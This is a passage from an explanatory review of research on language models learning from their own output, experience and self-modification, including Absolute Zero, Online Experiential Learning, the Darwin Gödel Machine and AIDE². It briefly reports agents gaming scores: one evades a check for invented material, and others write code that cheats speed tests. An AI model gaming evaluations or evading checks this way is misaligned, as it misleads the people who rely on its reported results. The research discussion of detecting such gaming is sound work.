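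Two rounds on one small model and one kind of task can't rule out compounding elsewhere. Strozzi also points out that the method never rewarded the model for exploring. Strozzi contrasts it with a reinforcement learning study in which a model, after thousands of training steps, solved problems that the original model had failed to solve at every number of attempts tested.

### Models that invent their own problems

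A fixed set of problems also becomes less useful as a model improves, so several systems let the model write its own. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes and solves programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. The solver might have to predict the output or work out which input produced it. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

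The proposing side gets no reward for a puzzle that the solver always or never gets right. For other puzzles, its reward rises as the solver's success rate falls. The puzzles can therefore get harder as the solver improves. Training raised the overall scores of models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 percentage points, respectively. The 7-billion-weight model also gained 15.2 points in mathematics, although it had trained only on code. The larger gains in larger models suggest that more capable models benefit more from such training. Each figure is a total for the whole run, so the results don't show whether any model learned faster as training went on.

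*R-Zero* (2025) extends the approach to problems without a code checker. A "challenger" writes questions on which a "solver" gives inconsistent answers, and the solver then trains on its most frequent answer to each question. One model with four billion weights gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks over three rounds. But as the questions became harder, the accuracy of these majority answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, according to VentureBeat. R-Zero's votes all come from one solver, which can repeat the same misunderstanding in every attempt, whereas Lee and colleagues' multiplication experiment used votes from separately trained models.

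Progress has also been hard to sustain in related systems. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a similar loop to train agents that search for information. The second round still brought average gains of 4.93% and 1.64% for the two solver sizes, but later results depended on solver size.

Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, followed a training loop for longer. Their model received only the name of a topic, such as abstract algebra, and wrote a question with a worked solution. The question was discarded unless the model reached the same answer again from the question alone and from a reworded version. Questions were also discarded if the model's answers always matched its own solution, because it had nothing left to learn from them. A "teacher" copy, whose weights were a running average of the model's recent weights, then received the solution and guided a "student" copy that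 received only the question.

The table gives the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, when it answered without reasoning first.

| Rounds completed | Accuracy | Average change per round since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | |
| 3 | 43.1% | +1.9 points |
| 7 | 47.7% | +1.2 points |
| 12 | 46.2% | −0.3 points |
| 20 | 46.2% | 0 |

The loop was useful for more rounds than Song and colleagues' result would suggest, but its gains shrank from the start and had stopped by round 12. Doubling the number of questions per round from 285 to 570 lowered the final score slightly. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that adding more self-generated data helped less and less, because repetition and mistakes by the verifier began to dominate.

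Much of the gain probably came from knowledge the model already had. When the same model could reason before answering, it scored 69.9% without any self-training, far above the 47.7% in the table. Self-training then raised its score by only 1.2 points. In another test, the researchers turned off the filters and replaced three quarters of the training answers with wrong ones, and the model that answered without reasoning still gained 3.3 points. Sick and colleagues say the method can only amplify existing knowledge. The gains are not necessarily trivial, because using knowledge reliably is also an ability. With reasoning allowed, the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 72.7% to 80.9%.

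Sick and colleagues also built their own version of R-Zero for comparison. Without reasoning, it raised their smaller model's average score by 3.5 points and their larger model's by 0.9. This is the opposite of the pattern in *Absolute Zero*, so larger models don't always gain more from inventing their own problems.

### Model collapse and the value of original data

Repeated training on a model's own output can also make it worse. Shumailov and others (2024), as summarised by Lee and colleagues, found that models trained repeatedly on unfiltered output from earlier models degenerate quickly and lose information about the original data, which is called model collapse. Rare material disappears first. If one sentence in 1,000 is about a rare bird, a random sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of containing none about it. A model that learns about birds only from such a sample can't pass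 that information on to the next model.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers can avoid the collapse by keeping the original data and adding the new output to it. For example, suppose a program estimates people's average height from 100 real measurements, invents 100 heights based on that estimate, calculates a new average, and repeats. If the invented heights replace the earlier data each time, every sample adds random error, and the tenth estimate has ten times the expected squared error of the first. If the program keeps all the data, each new sample is a smaller share of the total and adds less error, so the expected squared error never exceeds about 1.65 times its first value (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on).

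Keeping the original data prevents collapse in this example, but the later estimates are still no better than the first. To improve on it, the program would need more measurements or some way to tell which invented people were realistic. In self-training, that information has to come from the filter, so Schaul's condition of good feedback matters even when the original data are kept.

Retaining the original data may not be enough when the problems keep getting harder. Lee and colleagues kept their correct examples in every round, but without a filter for wrong answers, their models still failed at ordinary addition and multiplication. The old examples could help a model keep multiplying five-digit numbers correctly, but they couldn't be used to identify which of its new six-digit answers were wrong.

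## Experiments that train on text interactions, and how they compare with memory

A filter can only choose among answers that the model has already produced. Text games and code terminals add outside information, because their replies depend on rules that the model didn't write. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) describes a training loop that uses such replies and tests it on text versions of two puzzle games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid to a goal while avoiding two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. The researchers left the rules out of the instructions, so the models had to work them out from replies such as a message that a move had hit a wall.

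### Training a model to act on its own lessons

Online Experiential Learning has two stages. In the first, the model plays games and then reads 15 to 50 of the records one by one. After each record, it adds some general lessons to a list. Nobody tells it the right moves or gives it a score.

In the second stage, two copies of the model receive the same positions from more games. The student copy has only the game so far in its context. The teacher copy, whose weights stay frozen, also has the list of lessons. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes how likely each piece of that answer is given the lessons. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Afterwards the student should play as if it had the lessons in its context.

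In symbols, training minimises the average, over positions x, lists of lessons e and answers y, of

(1/|y|) Σₜ D( π_θ(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_T(· | e, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

The answer y is |y| tokens long, and π_θ and π_T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each possible next token. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. If the student gives "left" and "right" 50% each, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, it falls to 0.04.

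The student writes the answers, and its own probabilities weight the sum, so training mostly adjusts what the student already tends to do. A good move that the student almost never makes gets little weight.

The table shows the share of unseen maps that the models solved in one round of the loop.

| Game and model | No lessons | Lessons in context | Lessons trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
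| Sokoban, Qwen3 with 4 billion weights | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |

Most of the improvement came from having the lessons in the context, and training added a further 3.2 and 7.3 points. Dong and colleagues attribute the extra gain to the teacher's detailed guidance on positions from which no lessons had been extracted. Another, simpler reason is that the trained model had far more experience. The Frozen Lake lessons came from 15 games at a time, while the training stage used another 1,280.

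While the lessons stayed in the context, the pass rate rose with the number of games and then levelled off. The researchers attribute the levelling off to the context filling up. Part of that limit was their own choice, since they cut off the list of lessons at 2,048 or 8,192 tokens, a tiny fraction of what current models can take in.

The quality of the lessons mattered at least as much as where the model kept them. When the Sokoban model had raw game records in its context instead of lessons, it solved only 10.9% of the maps, and training on the raw records left it at 7.8%, about where it started. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, tested 300 lists of lessons on practice games and kept the best one. On Frozen Lake, the model scored 31.4% with the best list in context and 20.2% with lists picked at random.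 Training added between six and seven percentage points in both cases.

Even useful lists can contain serious mistakes. Some of the Sokoban lessons that Dong and colleagues published describe the boxes as obstacles and tell the player to walk to the target, although the aim is to push a box there.

### What happened in later rounds

The trained model then played new games, wrote new lessons and trained again, for up to three rounds. Each round raised the pass rate further. The paper describes the gains as consistent but plots the later rounds without giving exact figures, so it doesn't establish whether the gain per round grew or shrank. Even with exact figures, three rounds would be too few to tell exponential growth from steady growth.

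Dong and colleagues also see a virtuous cycle in the results for different model sizes. Three models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights started at similar pass rates, and the larger ones generally ended higher. They reason that larger models play better games and so extract better lessons. But the largest model also drew its lessons from 50 games, against 15 for the smallest, and had five times as many training steps per round, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of more training.

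By the third round, the smallest model's answers in Frozen Lake had shrunk to about 70% of their original length, so it could make about 1.4 times as many moves with the same amount of computation. Learning can speed up later learning in this way, but there is a limit to how short the answers can get.

The loop also did little damage to other abilities. Ye and colleagues tested how well the smallest model followed written instructions, a skill unrelated to the games. It scored 67.3% before training and 67.1% afterwards. When the student instead copied answers written by the teacher, the score fell to 65.1%. These tests are evidence that the model kept its old skills, but they don't show that learning one game helped with another.

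### Reinforcement learning in games and tool environments

Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores, without written lessons. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained models in several environments, including TextCraft, a game about crafting objects from recipes, and SciWorld, which simulates simple science experiments. The table gives results for a model with seven billion weights.

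| Environment | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | 42.0 | 91.0 |
| SciWorld | 1.5 | 50.5 |
| Answering questions with a search engine | 18.8 | 38.3 |
| Using websites | 9.8 | 26.0 |

The gains were largest where the rules were clear and the feedback was explicit. In TextCraft, the model went from solving 25 of the 31 simplest tasks to solving all of them, and from solving none of the 25 tasks at the third level of difficulty to solving 19. At the fourth level, it solved one of three.

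The number of turns allowed per task also affected the shape of the curve. In the search environment, agents allowed up to ten turns improved quickly and then collapsed, while those allowed five improved more steadily but reached a ceiling. Xi and colleagues got the best results by starting with few turns and raising the limit during training. As with the growing sums in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, people arranged for the task to grow with the model. The models were scored in environments where they had trained, so the scores don't show whether skill in TextCraft would help an agent use a website.

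Self-play has produced better evidence of transfer. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by having them play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. This raised a four-billion-weight model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%, without training on any such problems. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4%, but fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to only 39.7%. The researchers think the games taught habits of reasoning, such as going through a problem case by case, which became about as common in the model's mathematics as in its play.

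But models that had already had more training gained less. Two models that had only been pretrained gained about ten points, while one that already followed instructions gained 2.0 and one with earlier training in reasoning gained 1.4. On three games outside the training set, the model won 19% of the time against a fixed opponent before self-play and 72% after. An ordinary instruction-following model without the game training won 66%. Much of what self-play taught was probably general competence that other training also provides.

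Models trained against fixed opponents stopped improving once they had learned to exploit those opponents. Self-play avoided this, but improvement didn't clearly accelerate. Against a copy of itself from 16 training steps earlier, the model won 52.3% of games near the start, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. These differences are small enough to be noise, but if anything the model was improving more slowly as training went on.

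### Why reinforcement learning can start slowly

A common form of reinforcement learning compares a group of attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from their scores. With a 1% chance of success, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 15% of the time. With a 10% chance, it does so 81% of the time. Early progress can therefore speed up further progress. As the success rate approaches 100%, the effect reverses and progress slows, because the model also learns nothing from the scores when every attempt succeeds.

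*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy game to show how badly training can start. The player presses three coloured buttons in a row, and only one of the 18 possible sequences wins. In one run, the winning sequence was among those the model already tried most often, and training raised its success rate from 60% to 100% in eight updates. In another run, the model never pressed the winning sequence, even with 256 attempts per update, so it never improved. An agent that remembered which sequences had failed and didn't repeat them would need at most 18 attempts to win.

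*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches. After a first attempt, the model writes a reflection and tries again with the reflection in its context. Training then teaches the model to reproduce the improved behaviour without the reflection. The paper reports gains over ordinary reinforcement learning of up to 81% in Sokoban and 27% in Frozen Lake.

### Training during live use

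An agent can retry a game any number of times, but a person who has asked for a report usually comments on it once and moves on. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this situation with 2,000 office tasks and 1,800 tasks in AI research. Another AI agent played the user and gave one score and one comment per task.

A single comment can show that a report is bad without showing how to write a better one. Tan and colleagues' agent therefore made extra attempts later in a saved copy of the workspace, graded them using criteria based on the user's comment, and trained on those grades. Two small models improved more with this method than with methods that store past cases or skills, and they also improved on unseen tasks. The main risk is that the agent grades its attempts incorrectly, and a single comment may not be enough to detect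 the errors.

In *Sleep-Time Training*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that worked for a simulated user over four days and updated its weights overnight. A second model reviewed each day's failures and proposed corrected actions, which software replayed to check that they worked. Some instructions left out the user's preferences, so the agent could satisfy those preferences only if it had learned them on earlier days. The trained agent did better than agents with external memories and kept its gains from day to day. It also did better on 20 kinds of task that it hadn't practised.

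Both studies test something closer to the original claim than a puzzle on a small grid does, but neither shows that improvement compounds. Tan and colleagues measure the learning agent's average lead over a frozen copy across all the tasks, which doesn't show whether the lead grew. In the four-day study, the second model supplied some of the knowledge. That study's score can also rise faster than any of the abilities it measures, because it multiplies task completion, efficiency and respect for preferences. If each of these rises by 10%, the score rises by 33%.

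### The same information in context and in weights

A fair comparison of fine-tuning and in-context learning gives a model the same information both ways. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using invented facts that the model couldn't already know. After fine-tuning on statements that a fictional celebrity, Daphne Barrington, was the director of a certain film, the model almost never picked the right name when the question began with the film, but it was nearly always right when the same statements were in its context.

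The model also did better with the context when it had to combine two facts, such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon". The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a large, connected body of knowledge, perhaps because the model could also reach the answer through other facts. When the training text stated only which larger category something belonged to, working out its other properties was hard either way, and the context helped very little.

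Lampinen and colleagues then improved the fine-tuning by giving a model the facts in its context, having it write rephrasings, reversals and conclusions, and adding these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as putting the facts in context on the celebrity test, and better in many of the other tests. So a model can flexibly use a fact stored in its weights, but someone has to use compute to work out the fact's consequences before training.

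The same pattern appears when agents use experience from long tasks. Gou and colleagues let an agent attempt software tasks and text adventures several times, then tried different ways of using the records of those attempts.

| Use of the experience | 749 software tasks solved | Average score in six text adventures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Records in the context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning directly on the records | 8.0% | 17.8 |
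| Training on decisions made with the records in context | 51.4% | 43.8 |

Fine-tuning on the records teaches the model to repeat what it did, including its mistakes. The method in the last row, Experience Distillation, lets a teacher with the full record in context decide again what to do at each point, and trains the student on the new decisions. It did much better than two standard forms of reinforcement learning, which reached 17.7% on the software tasks and 29.9 in the adventures and used about 10 and 57 times as many attempts.

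These experiments mostly test whether a model remembers how to do the same tasks. Each software record ended in an accepted solution, and the agent then attempted the same problem again. After training, the model solved 46 percentage points more of the tasks it had practised. On 494 new software tasks, it improved by about four points, from 4.6% to 8.8%. This smaller gain was almost the same in code repositories the model had never seen as in familiar ones, which suggests that a small part of what it learned was general.

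Gou and colleagues' results also limit what one can conclude from Online Experiential Learning. On two text adventures, they tried having the student write the text for the teacher to grade, as that method does. This kept 9.1% and 0.4% of the benefit of having the records in context, while training on the teacher's decisions kept more than 96%. They suspect that the student, without the records, hardly ever produced the specific actions it needed to learn. This is less of a problem on a small grid with four possible moves, where a student will come across the right one often enough.

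### What lasts, what it costs and what can be undone

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) measured how much a model retained of ten conversations about software development. With the whole conversation in context, the model retained 90.1% of the knowledge. Assistants often summarise a long history to shorten it, and after three rounds of summarising the model retained 36.8%. When the researchers instead trained the day's conversation into a small set of added weights each night, the model retained 80.4% with nothing in its context. Training the history into weights is therefore worse than keeping it all in context, but better once it no longer fits and has to be shortened.

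The share that the weights retained stayed at 80% to 82% as conversations accumulated. This is impressive for memory, but it implies that total knowledge grew linearly with the amount of conversation.

Weights also have limited capacity. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) notes that this capacity grows with the size of the model. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that when an external store runs out of room, the remaining records stay intact. Once weights are full, however, new material overwrites old material that shares the same numbers, and the loss is harder to repair.

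Memory and training use compute at different times. Writing a note takes little compute, but the model has to process the note again each time it enters the context. Training takes a lot of compute up front, but using the result takes no extra. Suppose a list of lessons is 8,000 tokens long and training it into the weights takes as much compute as reading 100 million tokens. Training then uses less compute overall if the lessons are used more than 12,500 times. That makes it worthwhile for a skill that an agent uses all day, but not for a fact it rarely needs, such as a customer's holiday dates.

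Catastrophic forgetting depends heavily on the training method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that had reached similar performance on a new task, and found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better than fine-tuning on examples. Forgetting depended on how far training had shifted the model's answers on the new task, measured by a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives, so it tends to settle on a nearby solution. This protects old skills, but it also means that reinforcement learning can miss a solution far from the model's usual answers, as in the button game.

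Even if one update does little harm, a hundred may do more. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) warns that training one context after another into the same weights can cause severe forgetting. *Cortex* (2026) found that freezing parts of the network did not alone preserve earlier changes. Practising old questions alongside the new material worked much better, but it makes long-term growth harder because a model that has learned more has more to practise.

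Mistakes are easier to undo in a text memory than in a model's weights. If someone notices that a Sokoban lesson has boxes and obstacles mixed up, they can delete that line. Once the lesson has been trained into the weights, there is no single number they can delete to remove it. Developers can restore an earlier copy of the model, but they lose everything it has learned since.

Text is also easier to pass between different models, since any model can read it, but it may not be equally useful to all of them. In Frozen Lake, Dong and colleagues gave the smallest model lessons written by a larger one. After training, it solved 22.7% of the maps, compared with 31.1% with its own lessons. The larger model's strategies may have been too difficult for it to follow. But in the bank experiment with stored notes, Mistral did better with Claude's notes than with its own.

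Copies of the same model can share new weights exactly, but combining what two copies have learned separately is harder. *Position* (2026), which argues for combining several kinds of memory, says that merging even small sets of added weights remains difficult. One alternative is to train a single model on everyone's experience. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), training for several users together increased the gains from reinforcement learning, while memory-based methods worked about as well as before. This result partly supports Patel's idea of a central model that learns from all its copies.

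### Alternating between context and weights

An agent can learn quickly from its context, but the context fills up. Its weights can hold more, though they change slowly and training them can erase old skills. *Position* therefore proposes that agents use the context for rapid adaptation and periodically train the useful parts into the weights. Each training session would clear the context for another period of fast learning, starting from a higher level. Progress could then continue even though it levels off within each cycle. It would be exponential only if the gain per cycle rose in proportion to the level already reached.

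Gou and colleagues ran the longest series of this kind with text games. In each of five cycles, the agent played six games four times, and the researchers then trained its weights on the experience and cleared its context. Its average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 out of 100, so the gains accumulated in the weights. Both a steady gain of eight points per cycle and exponential growth of 46% per cycle fit these two figures. At the exponential rate, the score would reach the maximum by the seventh cycle. The agent played the same six games throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether it would have learned a new game faster.

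Two other studies found that earlier learning helped later training. In *Towards Effective Experiential Learning* (2026), models alternated between collecting experience and training for three rounds. Each round began at a higher accuracy than the last and stayed ahead for most of the training. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* reports that models that first trained on their own interactions, without rewards, reached higher final scores in later reinforcement learning. Both results show higher performance, but not necessarily faster learning.

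Gains mostly shrink over successive rounds in related methods for which researchers have published exact figures. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) trained a small model repeatedly on mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 55.5% to 58.6%, 61.2% and 62.1%, then fell to 61.0%. *Ask to Distill* (2026) used a larger model to teach a smaller one to write code. The first round added 11.5 points, and the next two added a total of 0.44. These models learned from problem sets or a stronger teacher, so an agent in a richer environment might keep finding new material for longer.

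Repetition can also lead a model to try fewer options. The system in *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) learns which parts of its network to update when it takes in new text. In one version, accuracy rose from 31.4% to 36.6% in the second round and then fell to 27.6% by the fourth. Over the same four rounds, the variety of its choices, scored out of 100, fell from 96 to 7. The system had settled on a few choices that had earned high rewards and rarely tried others.

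*Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* gives a theoretical reason for doubt as well. It argues that, in an idealised case, training contexts into a model one after another makes it behave as if it had all of them in its context at once. The model would then have the problems of a long context, such as being distracted by irrelevant material. Clearing the context would free space for new text, but the model would still have difficulty finding the right lesson among thousands.

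## Experiments in which a system changes how it learns

In most of the experiments so far, people set the rules for writing notes, choosing training data and checking answers, and those rules stayed the same while the system learned. Such a system can learn a lot without learning any faster. For example, an agent that learns ten useful lessons a day will have learned 1,000 after 100 days, but it will still be learning ten a day. If it also improves how it learns, so that its speed rises by 10% every ten days, it will be learning about 26 lessons a day after 100 days. Its growth is exponential for as long as the 10% gains continue.

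A better procedure raises k in the growth equation only once. For growth to compound, the better procedure must also be better at finding the next one. Experiments in which a system edits its own procedure therefore test compounding most directly.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of self-improving machines to the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Yudkowsky later defined recursive self-improvement as a growing capacity to improve, rather than better performance on tasks. In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Nobody can prove that a change will help a real AI agent, so today's researchers let the system make a change and then test it.

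### How to recognise a better improver

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call whatever proposes the changes the "improver". A changed improver is better if it produces later improvements faster or with fewer resources than the original would have. Researchers can check this with a swap test, in which they give the earlier and later improvers identical copies of one starting system and the same budget, then compare the results on tasks not used in the work. To show compounding, they would have to repeat the test with successive improvers and find that the advantage keeps growing.

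A rising score can't replace this test, because the system and its improver usually change together. Chen and colleagues give an example with two systems that both score zero. Any improver adds 0.1 to the first system's score and 0.8 to the second's. If an early improver works on the first system and a later one works on the second, the later improver looks eight times as good, although both improvers are equally capable. Gains can also shrink because a system is close to its ceiling, even while its improver gets better.

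Chance can also make useless changes look like improvements. Suppose a loop tests 99 proposals, none of which makes any difference, and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. If the errors in the scores are random and independent, the loop will accept 4.2 proposals on average.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with coding tests. The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, leaving the model's weights unchanged. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive. Agents with high scores and few descendants are most likely to be picked, but weak ones stay eligible because they sometimes lead to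 strong ones.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real software. The first agent solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. Some of the gain may therefore come from using more computation on each problem.

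Part of the apparent progress on Polyglot was luck. On the 50 problems used to guide the search, the best agent scored 38.0%, about seven points more than on the full benchmark. But the improvements carried over to new settings. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench problems, while the first agent solved 19.0%.

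To test whether self-improvement mattered, the researchers ran a version in which the first agent made all the changes. Its gains tapered off early, and it reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese explainer on how AI "teaches itself". The full system scored 11 points higher, which is the paper's best evidence that its agents got better at making improvements. The comparison isn't a swap test, though, because the two versions soon had different archives to work from, and better starting points could explain part of the lead.

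Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that an agent that scores higher on coding tests should also be better at improving itself, because changing an agent's code is a coding task. They acknowledge that this is an assumption. Fixing a bug that someone has described is different from working out what an agent lacks. The procedure for maintaining the archive and picking agents also stayed fixed, so the system could change only part of how it improved.

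One run took about two weeks, and the researchers call its costs significant. They leave open whether the system would have kept improving in a longer run. In a separate experiment meant to make agents invent less, the system sometimes gamed its score by evading the check for invented material instead of becoming more accurate, according to the Chinese explainer.

### AIDE² and its hidden grades

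Weco AI, a company that makes research agents, first released AIDE² in July 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for problems in machine learning, programming contests and agent design. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one's harness. The inner agent sees only a public score, but whether a rewrite is kept depends on a private grade on hidden data. Each agent gets the same budget in dollars, so it can't win by spending more.

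In an eight-day run, the loop tested 99 rewrites and accepted seven, five of them in the first 50 steps. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Chen and colleagues estimate that luck alone would lead the loop to accept about four of 99 useless rewrites, so the seven acceptances are weak evidence of real improvement. Two other complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

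Tests on four benchmarks that had no part in the selection are much more convincing.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (programming contests) | MLE-Bench (machine learning) | FML-Bench (research code) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0 | 0.262 |
| After step 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7 | 0.798 |
| After step 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9 | 0.793 |
| Weco's human-built agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6 | 0.404 |

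The final agent equalled or beat the human-built one on all four benchmarks. Its largest lead was in weather forecasting, which the selection tasks did not cover. But progress did not accelerate. On every benchmark, the agent gained far more in the first 47 steps than in the next 38, when two of its scores fell slightly.

The hidden grade was useful because about a quarter of the rewrites that received one and failed had beaten the current best agent on the public score. The researchers also tested for cheating on a new kind of task, writing fast code for graphics chips. They counted a program as a cheat if it ran faster in an isolated test but lost more than half of that speedup, or crashed, when used to train a real model. The share of programs that cheated fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, although the researchers had not selected agents for honesty.

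It is less clear whether another change made the agent better. One task's scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent added a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the flaw instead of exploiting it. But the repair could have raised the agent's grade without making it better at research.

The main run could not show recursive improvement in the strict sense, because Weco's human-built agent wrote all the rewrites. The researchers then ran a swap test, which they call an ignition test. They started from the step-47 agent and let either that agent or the human-built one drive the outer loop for 50 steps, three times each. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent driving and 0.782 with the human-built one.

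The step-47 agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-built agent took about 40. If that difference is real, the step-47 agent was the faster improver, as the criterion requires. Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to tell and say that more would be prohibitively expensive, though they don't give a total cost. According to the Chinese explainer, Weco claims only that self-improvement has become more cost-effective than human development, not that the improved agent is a better improver or that progress speeds up on a constant budget.

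### A model that edits its own weights

Changing a harness does not change the model itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and its graded answers on mathematics problems. The model could write code to change the weights and run itself up to 20 times to test the result. The software blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning.

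The model found that its finished answers were nearly always right, but that many answers never finished. In one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. Its most successful edit raised one setting by 0.5 in all 48 layers of a certain type. The share of answers that reached the limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, and accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. This is a substantial gain for about three hours on one GPU. Much of it came from finishing more answers, so it is weaker evidence that the model had learned new mathematics.

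Fan and colleagues describe accuracy as only rising over eight consecutive sessions. These are the results by session:

| Session | Outcome | Accuracy on new problems | Gain over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit submitted | 57.8% | 0.5 points |
| 2 | Edit submitted | 61.3% | 4.0 points |
| 3 to 7 | No edit submitted | Unchanged | None |
| 8 | Edit submitted | 63.8% | 6.6 points |

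The first gain is small enough to be due to chance. More importantly, the eight sessions were separate attempts that differed only in their random numbers. Each session began with the original weights, and each newly submitted edit replaced the previous one. If the three edits had come in the opposite order, accuracy on the same chart would have fallen from 63.8% to 57.8%. Three different results come out in rising order by chance one time in six.

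The curve therefore can't show whether improvement accelerates. Its gains don't steadily increase either: it rises by about half a point, then by 3.5 points, stays flat for five sessions, and then rises by 2.5 points. Fan and colleagues state that each session started afresh, and call the work a first step towards a recursive loop. The next step would be to let the edited model run the following session, and to check whether it finds better edits than the original does.

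Smaller models in the same family failed to improve themselves by editing their own weights. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit. The one with 4 billion added random noise to its weights, could no longer solve any problems in its own tests, and withdrew the changes. The one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The largest model measured how its internal activity differed between finished and unfinished answers, and dropped edits that its tests didn't support. This suggests that a system must reach some level of ability before self-editing helps, though each smaller model had only one session on its own weights. The results don't show that improvement speeds up beyond that level.

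### Learning to write better lessons

A system can also learn to write better training material for itself. In SEAL, a system from MIT, a model writes its own study material for a new task and then trains on it. Reinforcement learning rewards the material that leads to the best results after training. According to the Chinese explainer, this raised a small model's rate of successful adaptation from 20% to 72.5% on a set of reasoning puzzles.

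This is a large improvement in learning itself, but it is a single improvement, and people designed the outer part of the procedure. To show compounding, the better study material would have to help the model get even better at writing study material. SEAL also takes a lot of compute, because the only way to judge a piece of study material is to train a model on it and test that model.

*Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) applies a similar idea to notes, according to *递归自我改进* (虎嗅网, 2026), an overview on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. One part of the system does the task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third edits a playbook for future tasks. Training rewards the second and third parts based on how well later attempts go. The method outperformed the comparison systems on held-out tasks, but the overall harness stayed fixed.

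### How often researchers test the improver

Few studies have measured whether a changed system is better at improving itself. Chen and colleagues examined 114 experiments whose write-ups mentioned recursive self-improvement. In 90 of them, the researchers applied the term to their own system. Of the 26 experiments reported to have produced a better improver, 23 included some relevant comparison, but only four gave the earlier and later improvers identical starting points and equal budgets. Only 22% of the 90 studies reran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results properly. An AI assistant did much of the first reading and made a fair number of mistakes in a sample that people checked. A human reader separately checked the comparisons of improvers, so the count of four is more reliable than most of the other figures.

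An improver may have got better even if a study didn't test for it. Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, conclude that some systems have improved how they produce later changes in limited settings, but that existing studies do not yet establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), another survey, warns that a stronger agent isn't necessarily better at improving. Zhang, Hu and colleagues are more hopeful and present the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards self-accelerating systems. Their comparison with a fixed improver gives some support to that view, but a system could outperform a fixed improver and still slow down later.

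### The cost of checking each change

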